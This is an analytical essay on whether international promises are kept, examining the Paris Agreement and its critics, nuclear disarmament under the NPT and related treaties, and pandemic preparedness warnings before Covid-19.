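The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels, with countries "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. It relies on four procedures:

1. Each country submits a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. It chooses the size, the baseline year and the kind of target.
2. Every five years it submits a new pledge, which should go further than the last and reflect its "highest possible ambition".
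3. Every five years, starting in 2023, governments hold a global stocktake of their collective progress. They do not grade individual countries.
4. A committee of experts encourages countries to comply. It must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it has no penalties to impose.

These procedures do not ensure that the pledges add up to the goal. If the goal required a cut of 45 units and countries offered 15, the stocktake could show a shortfall of 30, but no country would have to make up the difference.

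Some of this weakness was deliberate. During the drafting, negotiators replaced "commitments" with "contributions" and deleted "fulfil" where the text dealt with pledges. Very late in the talks, the United States objected to a sentence saying developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide cuts. The French hosts changed "shall" to "should" and called the original a typographical error. An African delegate said "nobody's buying that". The change helped the American government join without taking on a new legal obligation.

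The treaty obliges each country to have a pledge and to take steps towards it, but not to achieve it. In a unanimous advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, read these duties more strictly than many governments had. It treated 1.5°C as the treaty's primary temperature goal, although John Kerry, the American Secretary of State in 2015, had reportedly described it as an aspiration. It also held that each country's pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to that goal. The court found that countries outside the treaty still have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a country that breaches its duties may owe reparations.

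The opinion gives poorer countries and campaigners a much stronger legal argument than the treaty alone. But advisory opinions are not binding, so a government that ignores this one will face consequences only if another court with jurisdiction applies the same reasoning.

### Four criteria from 2004

In the article on Kyoto that DeSombre answered, Gardiner listed what a better treaty would need. Optimists can argue that the Paris Agreement includes most of these things.

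| Criterion | What Gardiner asked for | What optimists point to |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | A tighter global cap than Kyoto's, falling over time | The temperature goals, net-zero emissions after 2050, and pledges that must grow stronger |
| Universality | Limits that almost every country accepts | Pledges covering over 90% of emissions, against about 30% under Kyoto |
| Compliance | Stricter rules, no easy exit, and links to trade and security | Public pledges that expose laggards, and the stocktake |
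| Fairness | Fair shares of the effort, and responsibility for harm that is now unavoidable | Money for poorer countries, including a fund for loss and damage |

Optimists defend the lack of penalties by arguing that strict rules may only drive countries away, as when Canada avoided Kyoto's penalties by leaving. They also argue that governments need less policing if they promise only what they are willing to do, and that competition for prestige and new markets may lead them to promise more.

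The pessimists' best evidence on the agreement's ambition is the gap between its goals and the countries' pledges. Shortly before the conference, mainstream analyses estimated that the first pledges would lead to warming of 2.6–3.6°C, which was well below the 4–5°C expected with no change of course but still above both goals. Many of the scenarios that kept the goals within reach assumed that people would later remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, the hope that Shue calls groundless.

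Although membership in the Paris Agreement is universal, some members' pledges allow their emissions to keep rising. In 2015 China pledged only that its emissions would peak by 2030. India promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 33–35% from 2005 levels. If its economy grew fourfold while that figure fell by 35%, its emissions would still rise by 160%. India had good reason to want room to grow, since the average Indian used about a third as much energy as the average person worldwide. The optimists still have the better case here, because a cap on global emissions is impossible without China and India, and under Paris both at least submit plans that others can examine and ask them to improve.

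Compliance is much weaker. Robert Keohane and Michael Oppenheimer, whom Gardiner quotes, argue that governments joined because membership brought prestige and required little of them. Keeping a pledge and then strengthening it is expensive, so the same motive will not make them do it. Gardiner adds that a "non-adversarial" process seems to rule out shaming, but the term applies to the expert committee, not to journalists, campaigners or rival governments. A greater obstacle is that countries never agreed on what a fair share would be, so a government accused of doing too little can always reply that it has done its part.

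The record on fairness is poor. In 2009 rich countries set a goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but they did not reach it until 2022. Loans reportedly made up about 70% of the funding that year. At Baku in 2024, governments agreed on $300 billion a year by 2035, although developing countries and an independent expert group had called for about $1.3 trillion. If inflation averages 2.5% a year, $300 billion in 2035 would buy what $229 billion bought in 2024.

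### What happens when people pledge and review

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have tested agreements of this kind in the laboratory. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), participants played in groups of ten. Each had ten chips that cost 10 cents each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few, each member lost €15. Before contributing, members proposed a group target and announced how much they would give, but neither was binding.

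When players knew that their group needed 150 chips, each could contribute an equal share of 15 for €6. Anyone who contributed less risked losing €15, and groups usually avoided the loss. When players knew only that the number needed was between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed.

Players could agree on an ambitious target and still each have a reason not to meet it. Suppose a group has contributed more than 100 chips and a player is considering adding an expensive one, which costs €1. The chip would cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each member, and pay each member another 5 cents. The group would gain €2 in all, but the player would get back only 20 cents of the €1.

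In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether having members review one another's conduct helps. The review led people to set higher targets and pledge more, but had little effect on how much they gave.

The participants were strangers playing for small sums, whereas governments deal with one another for decades and answer to voters, so a bad review may hurt them more. The experiments also leave out technologies that become cheaper as more people use them. But the version in which cooperation collapsed is the more realistic one, because scientists cannot say exactly where the climate's dangerous thresholds lie. The results cast serious doubt on the expectation that review alone will turn weak pledges into strong action.

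### The dispute with the UN Environment Programme

Gardiner rejects the common defense that Paris was only a first step and that its critics are dismissing a good agreement because it is imperfect. He argues that governments cannot keep calling every agreement a first step after thirty years of talks, and that first steps need not be weak. The ozone treaties did begin with a weak agreement, but each later one tightened what came before, whereas Paris replaced Kyoto's binding targets with voluntary pledges.

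The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which compares countries' pledges every year with the cuts the Paris goals require, offers a more detailed defence. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming this century of 2.8°C under current policies and 2.3–2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges. Gardiner reports that UNEP still denied that Paris had failed, and called it "indisputable" that the agreement had been a pivotal force for climate action. It gave four reasons: lower projections of warming, progress on net-zero pledges, better governance and accountability, and the faster spread of renewable energy.

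Warming projections have improved. They stood at 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Gardiner objects first to measuring progress from that baseline. He compares UNEP to a coach who promises to win everything, misses the playoffs, and takes credit for beating a couple of weak teams. Governments set out to prevent dangerous warming, so we should judge them by whether they are preventing it.

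By that standard, Paris is failing. But UNEP can reply that the world is better off than it would have been without the agreement. Anyone deciding whether to replace it would need to know both how far it has fallen short and whether an alternative would have done better.

That reply depends on showing that Paris caused the improvement, and here Gardiner has the better argument. Clean energy became cheaper for many reasons, and some countries pledged what they already planned to do. In 2019 UNEP found that emissions were roughly what it had expected without new policies, and called the previous ten years a "lost decade".

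Later figures are more encouraging. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 but by only 0.8% a year since 2016. Had the earlier rate continued, emissions would now be roughly 8% higher. It is therefore hard to argue that nothing has changed. But the pandemic, cheaper technology and national policies all contributed, and nobody knows how many of those policies governments would have adopted without Paris, so "indisputable" is far too strong.

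Year-to-year changes in projected warming are a poor guide to what governments have done. Projected warming under governments' pledges fell by about 0.3°C in 2025, but a new method accounted for 0.1°C of that, and the American withdrawal was expected to cancel another 0.1°C. *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that UNEP put the figure at 2.6°C in October 2026. The projection for current policies was still 2.8°C.

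The 2026 edition also shows how much the size of the emissions gap depends on the baseline scenario. UNEP concluded that it was too late to limit warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot, so it adopted a new scenario in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and then has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This change lowers the gap between pledged and required emissions in 2035 from 25 billion tonnes to 16 billion, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary.

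UNEP had good reason to drop a path that nobody can now follow, and it published both numbers. But the change shrank the gap by more than a third without any cut in emissions, and a government that quoted only the new figure could make years of delay look like progress. Even by the new standard, emissions must fall 45% from 2025 levels by 2035, but the pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

### How safe is safe enough?

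Gardiner also objects to the probabilities behind such projections. In 2024 the research group Climate Action Tracker projected warming of 2.7°C by 2100, with a 50% chance that warming would be higher. It put the chance of 3.0°C or more at 33% and of 3.6°C or more at 10%. UNEP normally gives a headline figure that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, and in 2025 it added a 90% chance to its main graph.

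| What countries do | 66% chance of staying below | 90% chance of staying below | Top of the error bar for the 90% figure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C | 3.3°C | 4.6°C |
| Also keep their unconditional pledges | 2.5°C | 2.9°C | 4.0°C |
| Also keep pledges that depend on conditions such as foreign aid | 2.3°C | 2.8°C | 3.9°C |

Gardiner welcomes the addition. He thinks accepting a one-in-ten chance of more than 3.3°C is irresponsible, since some researchers associate warming of 4–5°C with a threat to civilization. He is surely right that the choice of probability is an ethical one, because the people who will live with the result had no say in it. Countries that agree to keep warming well below 2°C also commit to very little if a 50% chance of success is good enough.

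Keeping all the pledges would still lower projected warming by 0.5°C at either probability, so the choice of probability does not settle whether there has been progress. A stricter standard shows that more danger remains, but not that the pledges are worthless.

If countries also kept their net-zero pledges, the 90% figure would fall to 2.3°C. But the evidence on this point favours Gardiner, because most of the deadlines are around the middle of the century, when the leaders who set them will have left office, and in 2023 UNEP itself found no grounds for confidence that countries would meet them.

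The evidence on governance mostly supports him as well. The first stocktake, in 2023, should have led to stronger pledges for 2035. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) found that only 60 parties, accounting for 63% of emissions, had submitted or announced a 2035 pledge by the end of September 2025. A year later about two-thirds of countries had submitted new pledges, but the gap described above remained. UNEP can fairly say that countries would have no common timetable without the agreement.

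UNEP's argument about renewables has the best support. Solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. Gardiner replies that fossil fuels still supply over 80% of the world's energy, a share that has hardly moved in nearly thirty years, and that clean energy may only add to total energy use. So far the evidence fits neither a rapid transition nor mere addition. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes, slightly less than the year before, but the difference is well within the uncertainty in the estimates.

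### The American withdrawal and the Antalya summit

Gardiner argues that the agreement is fragile because negotiators designed it largely to keep the United States in, and the United States has now left twice. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* links American policy changes to about 0.1°C of extra warming. But Carbon Brief reported that in 2025 UNEP expected lower emissions elsewhere to outweigh the effect of those changes in the coming years. The second withdrawal has damaged the agreement but not ended it, perhaps because the agreement demands so little that other countries have little reason to leave.

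In November 2026 governments met in Antalya, Turkey, for COP31, the annual UN climate conference. It ran two days late and ended without an overall political agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a proposed "Antalya pact" that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for insisting on the fossil fuel language and say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance.

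Governments agreed on 36 other items, and about 80 countries signed up to a target of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035. Governments could not agree on what national pledges should contain and postponed guidance on the subject to the next session, so it will remain hard to compare countries' efforts.

The outcome at Antalya is some evidence against the view that climate diplomacy produces only shadow solutions. Governments that wanted only a flattering text could have signed one, but some refused, giving up an announcement they could have called historic. However, the EU could also please its own voters by standing firm on fossil fuels while offering less money than poorer countries wanted.

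Paris fits the definition of a shadow solution better than Kyoto did in one respect, because each government writes its own pledge and its narrower interests can shape the content directly, without any bargaining. Leaders also oversold the result. President Obama called it "the strong agreement the world needed", although analysts had already calculated that the pledges would miss its goals. But the 1.5°C goal came from vulnerable countries and now supports legal claims against powerful ones, which suggests that the agreement does not serve only the powerful. Paris is perhaps best described as a real goal attached to national policies, many of which may be shadow solutions.

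### What could do better

In a commentary also called *We Never Had Paris*, Shahar and Schmidtz (2026) accept that the agreement failed but think the failure was ordinary, because leaders enjoy the applause for making promises and leave their successors to keep them. They would rely less on treaties and more on invention, business and local reform. Their main example is extreme poverty, which fell from over 43% of the world's population in 1972 to under 10% today without any global plan.

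The comparison with escaping poverty is weaker than it looks, because people who escape poverty benefit from their own efforts, as do the companies that employ them, while cutting emissions mainly benefits people who are not yet born and cannot pay for it. Decentralized effort works well when clean technology also saves money for those who adopt it, which is increasingly true of electricity but not yet of everything else. Gardiner similarly observes that countries do not leave national defence to local initiative.

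The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf has argued that if clean energy costs less than fossil fuels, the present generation no longer has to make a sacrifice for later ones. In *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, Fritsch (2026) replies that investors look for profit, not low prices. Suppose a solar farm produces a unit of energy for 3 cents and competition holds its price to 3.1 cents, while an oil company produces a unit for 6 cents and sells it for 9. Solar is cheaper, but the oil company earns a larger margin. Fritsch therefore wants public ownership of energy resources and infrastructure.

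This explains well why low prices have not ended fossil fuel investment, but it is weaker support for public ownership. Governments already own many of the largest fossil fuel producers, and Gardiner points out that the Soviet states had a poor environmental record. Fritsch accepts that any economic system can pass costs to the future. Public ownership would give investment decisions to governments, whose short time horizons are part of the problem.

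Bourban once hoped to repair the agreement by scoring each country's pledge for fairness, but gave up on this after the first round of revisions. In *Climate Policy after Paris* (2026), he wants to concentrate on national and city governments instead. A national government could cut fossil fuel subsidies, put a price on emissions, spend the proceeds on renewables and compensate poor households without waiting for a treaty.

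Gardiner prefers a global constitutional convention that would design institutions to protect future generations. Bourban likes the idea but fears it would take too long. Gardiner answers that the American constitutional convention took only a few months. He adds that cities and countries have been acting independently for decades without cutting emissions nearly enough.

The American precedent is not reassuring, since it involved a few neighbouring states that already had a common congress. Gardiner's second point is stronger, but it also applies to his own proposal, because the governments that would have to approve a convention are the same ones that would not accept a binding "shall" in Paris. A national policy at least needs only one country's consent, and it could make a stronger treaty easier to join later.

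## Nuclear disarmament promises

The Paris Agreement obliges governments to have a climate pledge but not to fulfil it. Lawyers have long disputed whether there is a similar gap in an older promise, to negotiate an end to nuclear weapons, which governments made in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Governments began signing the treaty in 1968, and it now has 191 parties.

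The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons for now because they had exploded one before 1967, but they must not help anyone else get them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and the promise in Article VI. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

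Article VI of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. Members must also negotiate a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which would cover conventional weapons too. The arms race should end "at an early date", but the article sets no date for disarmament.

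Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, traces the treaty's disarmament article to non-nuclear countries' fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The superpowers accepted a Mexican proposal because they wanted those countries to sign, but they kept only the proposal's phrase about good-faith negotiations and dropped its list of specific objectives.

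### A duty to try or a duty to succeed

In 1996 the International Court of Justice answered a question from the UN General Assembly about whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. According to the summary in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court found that using the weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not say whether this was true when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the president's casting vote decided it.

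The judges then agreed unanimously, though nobody had asked them about it, that governments must pursue and "bring to a conclusion" disarmament negotiations. The Court found that Article VI imposes both what lawyers call an obligation of conduct, such as a student's duty to attend lectures, and an obligation of result, such as a duty to pass the exam.

Christopher Ford, who later oversaw policy on weapons of mass destruction at the White House, disagrees. Ford (2007), in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, argues as follows:

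1. The opinion is only advisory, and the meaning of Article VI was not part of the question.
2. The drafters wrote exact duties elsewhere in the treaty, so they could have written "conclude" if they had meant it.
3. A government can negotiate honestly and fail because others do not.
4. India and Egypt wanted the treaty to require actual disarmament measures, and they lost the argument.
5. The preamble treats an easing of international tension as something that makes disarmament possible, so other countries share responsibility for bringing it about.

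At a debate hosted by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), the legal scholar Daniel Joyner replied that the nuclear states are still in breach because they have negotiated about arms control, which manages arsenals, but not about disarmament, which would abolish them.

Ford's reading fits the words of Article VI better than the Court's does. But a duty of good faith must rule out something, and Joyner reasonably argues that governments can negotiate limits on their weapons forever without ever negotiating to give them up. Ford's argument is also awkward for the nuclear-armed governments it defends. The stronger the legal case that Article VI requires only an honest effort from them, the less the other countries received for promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, a promise that inspectors can check.

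In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed countries at the International Court of Justice for allegedly breaking a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges dismissed those three cases without deciding whether any of the countries had broken that duty.

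### Promises under review

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse. In 2000 they agreed on thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear states to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010 they adopted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament.

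The table compares some of these promises with what followed. Its last two rows draw on *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the world's arsenals.

| Promise | Made in | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bring a complete ban on nuclear tests into force | 2000 and 2010 | Nine countries whose ratification it needs are still missing |
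| Negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, with a five-year target in 2000 | 2000 and 2010 | The five years passed without negotiations |
| Bring the START II treaty into force and preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 2000 | START II never took effect, and the United States left the other treaty in 2002 |
| Bring the New START treaty into force | 2010 | It took effect in 2011 and expired in 2026 |
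| Reduce the role of nuclear weapons in security policy | 2000 and 2010 | Countries are relying on them more |
| Be more open about arsenals | 2000 and 2010 | Britain and France have stopped publishing the size of theirs |

Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitored the 2010 plan, concluded in 2014 that governments were much further behind on disarmament than on non-proliferation or civilian nuclear energy. The group campaigns for abolition, but little in the table contradicts its finding. Even the clearest success was less impressive than it looks, because the plan mostly asked Russia and the United States to follow through on New START, which they had signed a month before the 2010 conference opened.

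Commentators also disagree about whether such promises are binding. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, calls them "solemn, negotiated legal commitments". Ford argues that the 2000 conference could have adopted an agreed interpretation of Article VI but did not.

The next conference, in 2005, failed, and so did those of 2015, 2022 and 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) gives the immediate causes of the last three failures. In 2015 the United States rejected a plan for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. In May 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it. Iran also wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

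None of these quarrels was about whether the five nuclear states were disarming. By the end of the 2026 conference, the draft document had shrunk from 13 pages to eight and contained little about disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what diplomats removed or weakened, including references to the urgency of disarmament, no first use, a successor to New START, and criticism of growing arsenals. They also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

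Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments, even while accusing one another of starting an arms race. They left only a call for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control talks. The United States said it would have accepted this version. If everyone had, the five could have announced a disarmament agreement that required almost nothing of them.

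The text did have some value. It would have set up discussions of the nuclear states' national reports at the next conference, though Rauf complains that a late change moved the discussions behind closed doors. It also kept a call to ratify the test ban, which American diplomats had tried to delete.

States without nuclear weapons can also have mixed motives. Chatham House's *Disarmament as Politics* points out that some countries that pressed hardest for disarmament in the 1960s also had nuclear ambitions, and that such advocacy can still give cover to governments that want to weaken non-proliferation. In 2026 Iran accused the Western nuclear powers of violating their obligations, an accusation that could be correct even if it was self-serving. *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (Yeaw, 2026) complained that Iran was itself denying inspectors access to its highly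 enriched uranium.

### The test ban that left the tests

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is harder to judge. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after radioactive fallout from their tests had spread around the world and reached children's milk. All three stopped these tests, but France and China did not join and carried out such tests for years.

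The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty protected future people as well as the living, because some of the carbon-14 produced by atmospheric tests stays radioactive for thousands of years. But the treaty still allowed underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and the arms race continued.

A complete ban was genuinely difficult to agree on because instruments could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes, and the Americans wanted seven inspections a year while the Soviets offered three. But some of the people whose support the treaty needed also wanted testing to continue. President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests to win over his generals and the Senate.

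The treaty was a real solution to fallout but only a partial one to the arms race. The three governments were open about this and did not present it as the end of the nuclear danger, so it is not a good example of a shadow solution. In the preamble, they promised to seek an end to all tests "for all time", words that the NPT repeated five years later. Kennedy told Americans on television that the treaty was "not the millennium".

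The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, followed this first step only in 1996, after the Cold War had ended. It is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first. Rauf lists the nine that have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

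Since 1998, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon. The United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020, which China denies. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, may therefore have restrained governments more than Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. One likely reason is that the test ban is precise and a worldwide network of sensors can detect violations, while Article VI requires negotiations in good faith, which nobody can measure.

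### The case for the nuclear states

The nuclear states can point to a drop of more than four-fifths in the world's warheads, from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026. Ford calls the American record of compliance excellent.

The timing supports their claim that disarmament depends on security. The total kept growing for about sixteen years after the NPT came into force, then fell steeply as the Cold War ended. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without negotiating a treaty. But if better relations caused the cuts, the cuts are weak evidence that governments felt bound by Article VI.

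For future people, the size of the cuts matters more than the reason for them. A war fought with 12,000 warheads would probably do less lasting damage than one fought with 70,000. But the cuts do more to limit the damage from the worst possible war than to reduce the chance of war.

The nuclear states also argue that their weapons prevent war. The great powers fought two world wars in the first half of the twentieth century and have not fought each other on that scale since. NATO governments add that American protection gives allies such as Germany less reason to build nuclear weapons. If these arguments are right, disarming too soon could endanger later generations, and keeping the weapons would be a way to protect those generations rather than leave them the problem.

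Eighty years without a nuclear war does not show whether deterrence is fairly dangerous or fairly safe, because that record would be likely either way. At the top of Hellman's range, an annual risk of 0.5%, the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war is about 67% (0.995⁸⁰). At the bottom, 0.02%, it is about 98%. The argument for deterrence also justifies having some nuclear weapons more easily than having the present number, since China relied for decades on an arsenal of a few hundred.

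### Fewer warheads, more weapons ready for use

SIPRI's figures for the past two years show how a falling total can mislead.

| Warheads worldwide | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | 3,912 | 4,012 |
| In storage for potential use | 5,702 | 5,733 |
| Retired and waiting for dismantlement | 2,627 | 2,442 |
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 |

The total number of nuclear warheads fell by 54 in a year, while the number available for use rose by 131. A government could truthfully say that the world has fewer nuclear weapons than a year ago, although the only ones being dismantled are those that no one planned to use. Kristensen and Korda (2026) caution in *World nuclear forces* that part of the increase comes from a revised estimate of Russia's forces. They also expect new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon, so the total may start to rise.

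All nine nuclear-armed countries are modernizing their arsenals. Kristensen and Korda think this goes "well beyond simple maintenance". China has about 620 warheads, 20 more than a year earlier. In 2021 Britain raised the upper limit on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads, and in March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in France's stockpile. The United States is building a new land-based missile called Sentinel, and because of delays it now expects to keep the old missiles until at least 2050. Replacing old weapons can make an arsenal safer and doesn't rule out later cuts. But a government that orders missiles for the second half of the century probably doesn't expect to disarm before then.

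The critics' other main evidence is the end of New START. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let them inspect each other. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Rauf says this leaves the two countries without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

Each government blames another. The United States wants talks that include China. China replies that the countries with the largest arsenals should go first. This position is reasonable given that China has about a seventh of Russia's usable warheads, but less so given that its arsenal is growing fastest. Russia proposed that it and the United States keep to the old limits for another year. But the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* reports that, after the review conference, Russia's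 deputy foreign minister said the conditions for a substantive dialogue were "fundamentally lacking".

Appeals to such conditions are hard to refute because nobody has defined the conditions. The first Trump administration launched a diplomatic initiative, Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, to identify them. Critics suspected it was a way to delay disarmament, and *Creating the Environment for Nuclear Disarmament* (2020) examines whether it could count as a good-faith measure under Article VI. The nuclear states also help create the conditions they complain about, since each new missile gives a rival another reason to feel insecure.

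Sincere governments could get stuck in the same way. Two countries that both wanted to disarm might each wait for the other because neither trusted the other enough to start. A fairer test of sincerity is how governments treat steps that require little trust. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so ratifying the test ban would mostly formalize what it already does. Britain and France could publish their warhead numbers again, though they might answer that secrecy helps a small arsenal deter a large one. It is harder to think of a security reason for deleting the principle that nobody may keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, since accepting it would not have required any country to give up a warhead.

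The NPT as a whole is not a shadow solution. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, and this protects future people as well as the living. The treaty's disarmament promise is a much better candidate. It helped the nuclear states get the restrictions they wanted on everyone else, and they still reaffirm it when doing so requires nothing of them. The Lieber Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Part II* records that in January 2022 the treaty's five nuclear states declared that they remained committed to Article VI. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and made nuclear threats to keep other countries out of the war.

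### A ban without the countries that have the bomb

In 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in 2021. According to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026), the treaty has 75 members, and another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it. No nuclear-armed country has joined, and Rauf says none of the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT has even sent observers to the treaty's meetings.

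The treaty is shallow, since nearly all its members had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT. But it fits the definition of a shadow solution poorly, because its members don't claim to have solved the problem. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that their first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", expressed alarm at the modernization of arsenals, and called on every other country to join. These governments gain very little from the treaty's weakness, apart from some moral credit.

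The treaty may be more useful for exposing empty promises by other governments. Before 2017 a nuclear state could say that it favoured disarmament and was waiting for a suitable text. Now that a text exists, such a state must either defend deterrence openly, as France does, or explain what a better treaty would contain. Boycotting the negotiations was also awkward for countries that have a duty, even on Ford's narrow reading of Article VI, to pursue disarmament talks in good faith. They can reply that the article does not oblige them to join any particular negotiation, and that a ban is dangerous without a proven way to detect cheating.

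Exposure works only if somebody punishes the government, and voters in Britain or France can do that more easily than people in Russia, China or North Korea. Pressure from the treaty could therefore weaken some nuclear states without affecting their rivals. In a version of the stepping-stone argument, supporters have to hope that the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons less respectable everywhere. SIPRI's figures show no sign of this so far.

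The treaty's members also made a promise of their own at the New York conference, where they agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapon use and testing. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they put off creating the trust fund that would help pay for it. The members could create this fund without Russia or the United States, though they cannot make either country disarm.

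## Pandemic preparedness before and after Covid-19

Unlike promises of nuclear disarmament, pandemic preparations have been tested by a real disaster. Covid-19 spread worldwide in 2020, only months after experts had listed what was missing and a prominent index had ranked countries by how ready they seemed.

### What governments had heard by 2019

In September 2019, about three months before the first known cases of Covid-19, *A World at Risk* warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report came from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up the year before. It described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends.

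The Board praised some progress, such as faster detection of Ebola and South Korea's containment of a dangerous coronavirus, MERS, in 2018. But G7 leaders had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build the capacities that international health rules require, and had not monitored whether they kept the promise. Fifty-nine countries had written national plans for health emergencies and 51 had worked out the cost, but none had paid for its plan in full.

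The World Bank also had an insurance scheme meant to pay out early in an outbreak. The Board found that it wasn't working because its payment thresholds were too high. The scheme looked like a shadow solution, since donors could point to it while little money reached anyone. But the Bank was already redesigning it, as one would expect after an honest mistake.

The Board estimated that acceptable preparedness would cost $1–2 per person a year in most countries. It also cited an estimate that an influenza pandemic like that of 1918 would cost the world economy $3 trillion, or about $390 for each person alive in 2019. If such a pandemic came once a century, the average loss would be about $3.90 per person a year. Preparedness would then pay for itself if it prevented about a quarter to a half of that loss, without counting the lives saved. The case for spending the money therefore did not depend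 on a pandemic arriving the following year.

The Board asked for seven actions and set progress indicators for September 2020. One indicator was that governments would develop options for sharing samples, genetic data and medicines for dangerous diseases other than influenza. Governments are still negotiating how to share them.

### Two rehearsals

In October 2016, the UK government tested its response to a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which lasted three days and involved more than 950 people, according to its *Annex A* (2020). The exercise report, which the government later published as *Annex B*, found the command structures sound but the country's plans and capability "currently not sufficient to cope" with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. The New Statesman quotes the chief medical officer, Sally Davies, telling a conference in November 2016 that "we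 could not cope with the excess bodies".

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), dated nine months after the exercise, called for very little action. In it, the agency's medical director suggested that the appropriate organizations review the lessons to see whether further action was appropriate, which they could do without changing anything. The public could not press for more, because the full findings stayed unpublished until someone leaked them to the *Guardian* in May 2020. BreakingNews.ie's *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* (2020) notes that the findings included doubts about whether social care could provide the support needed in a serious outbreak.

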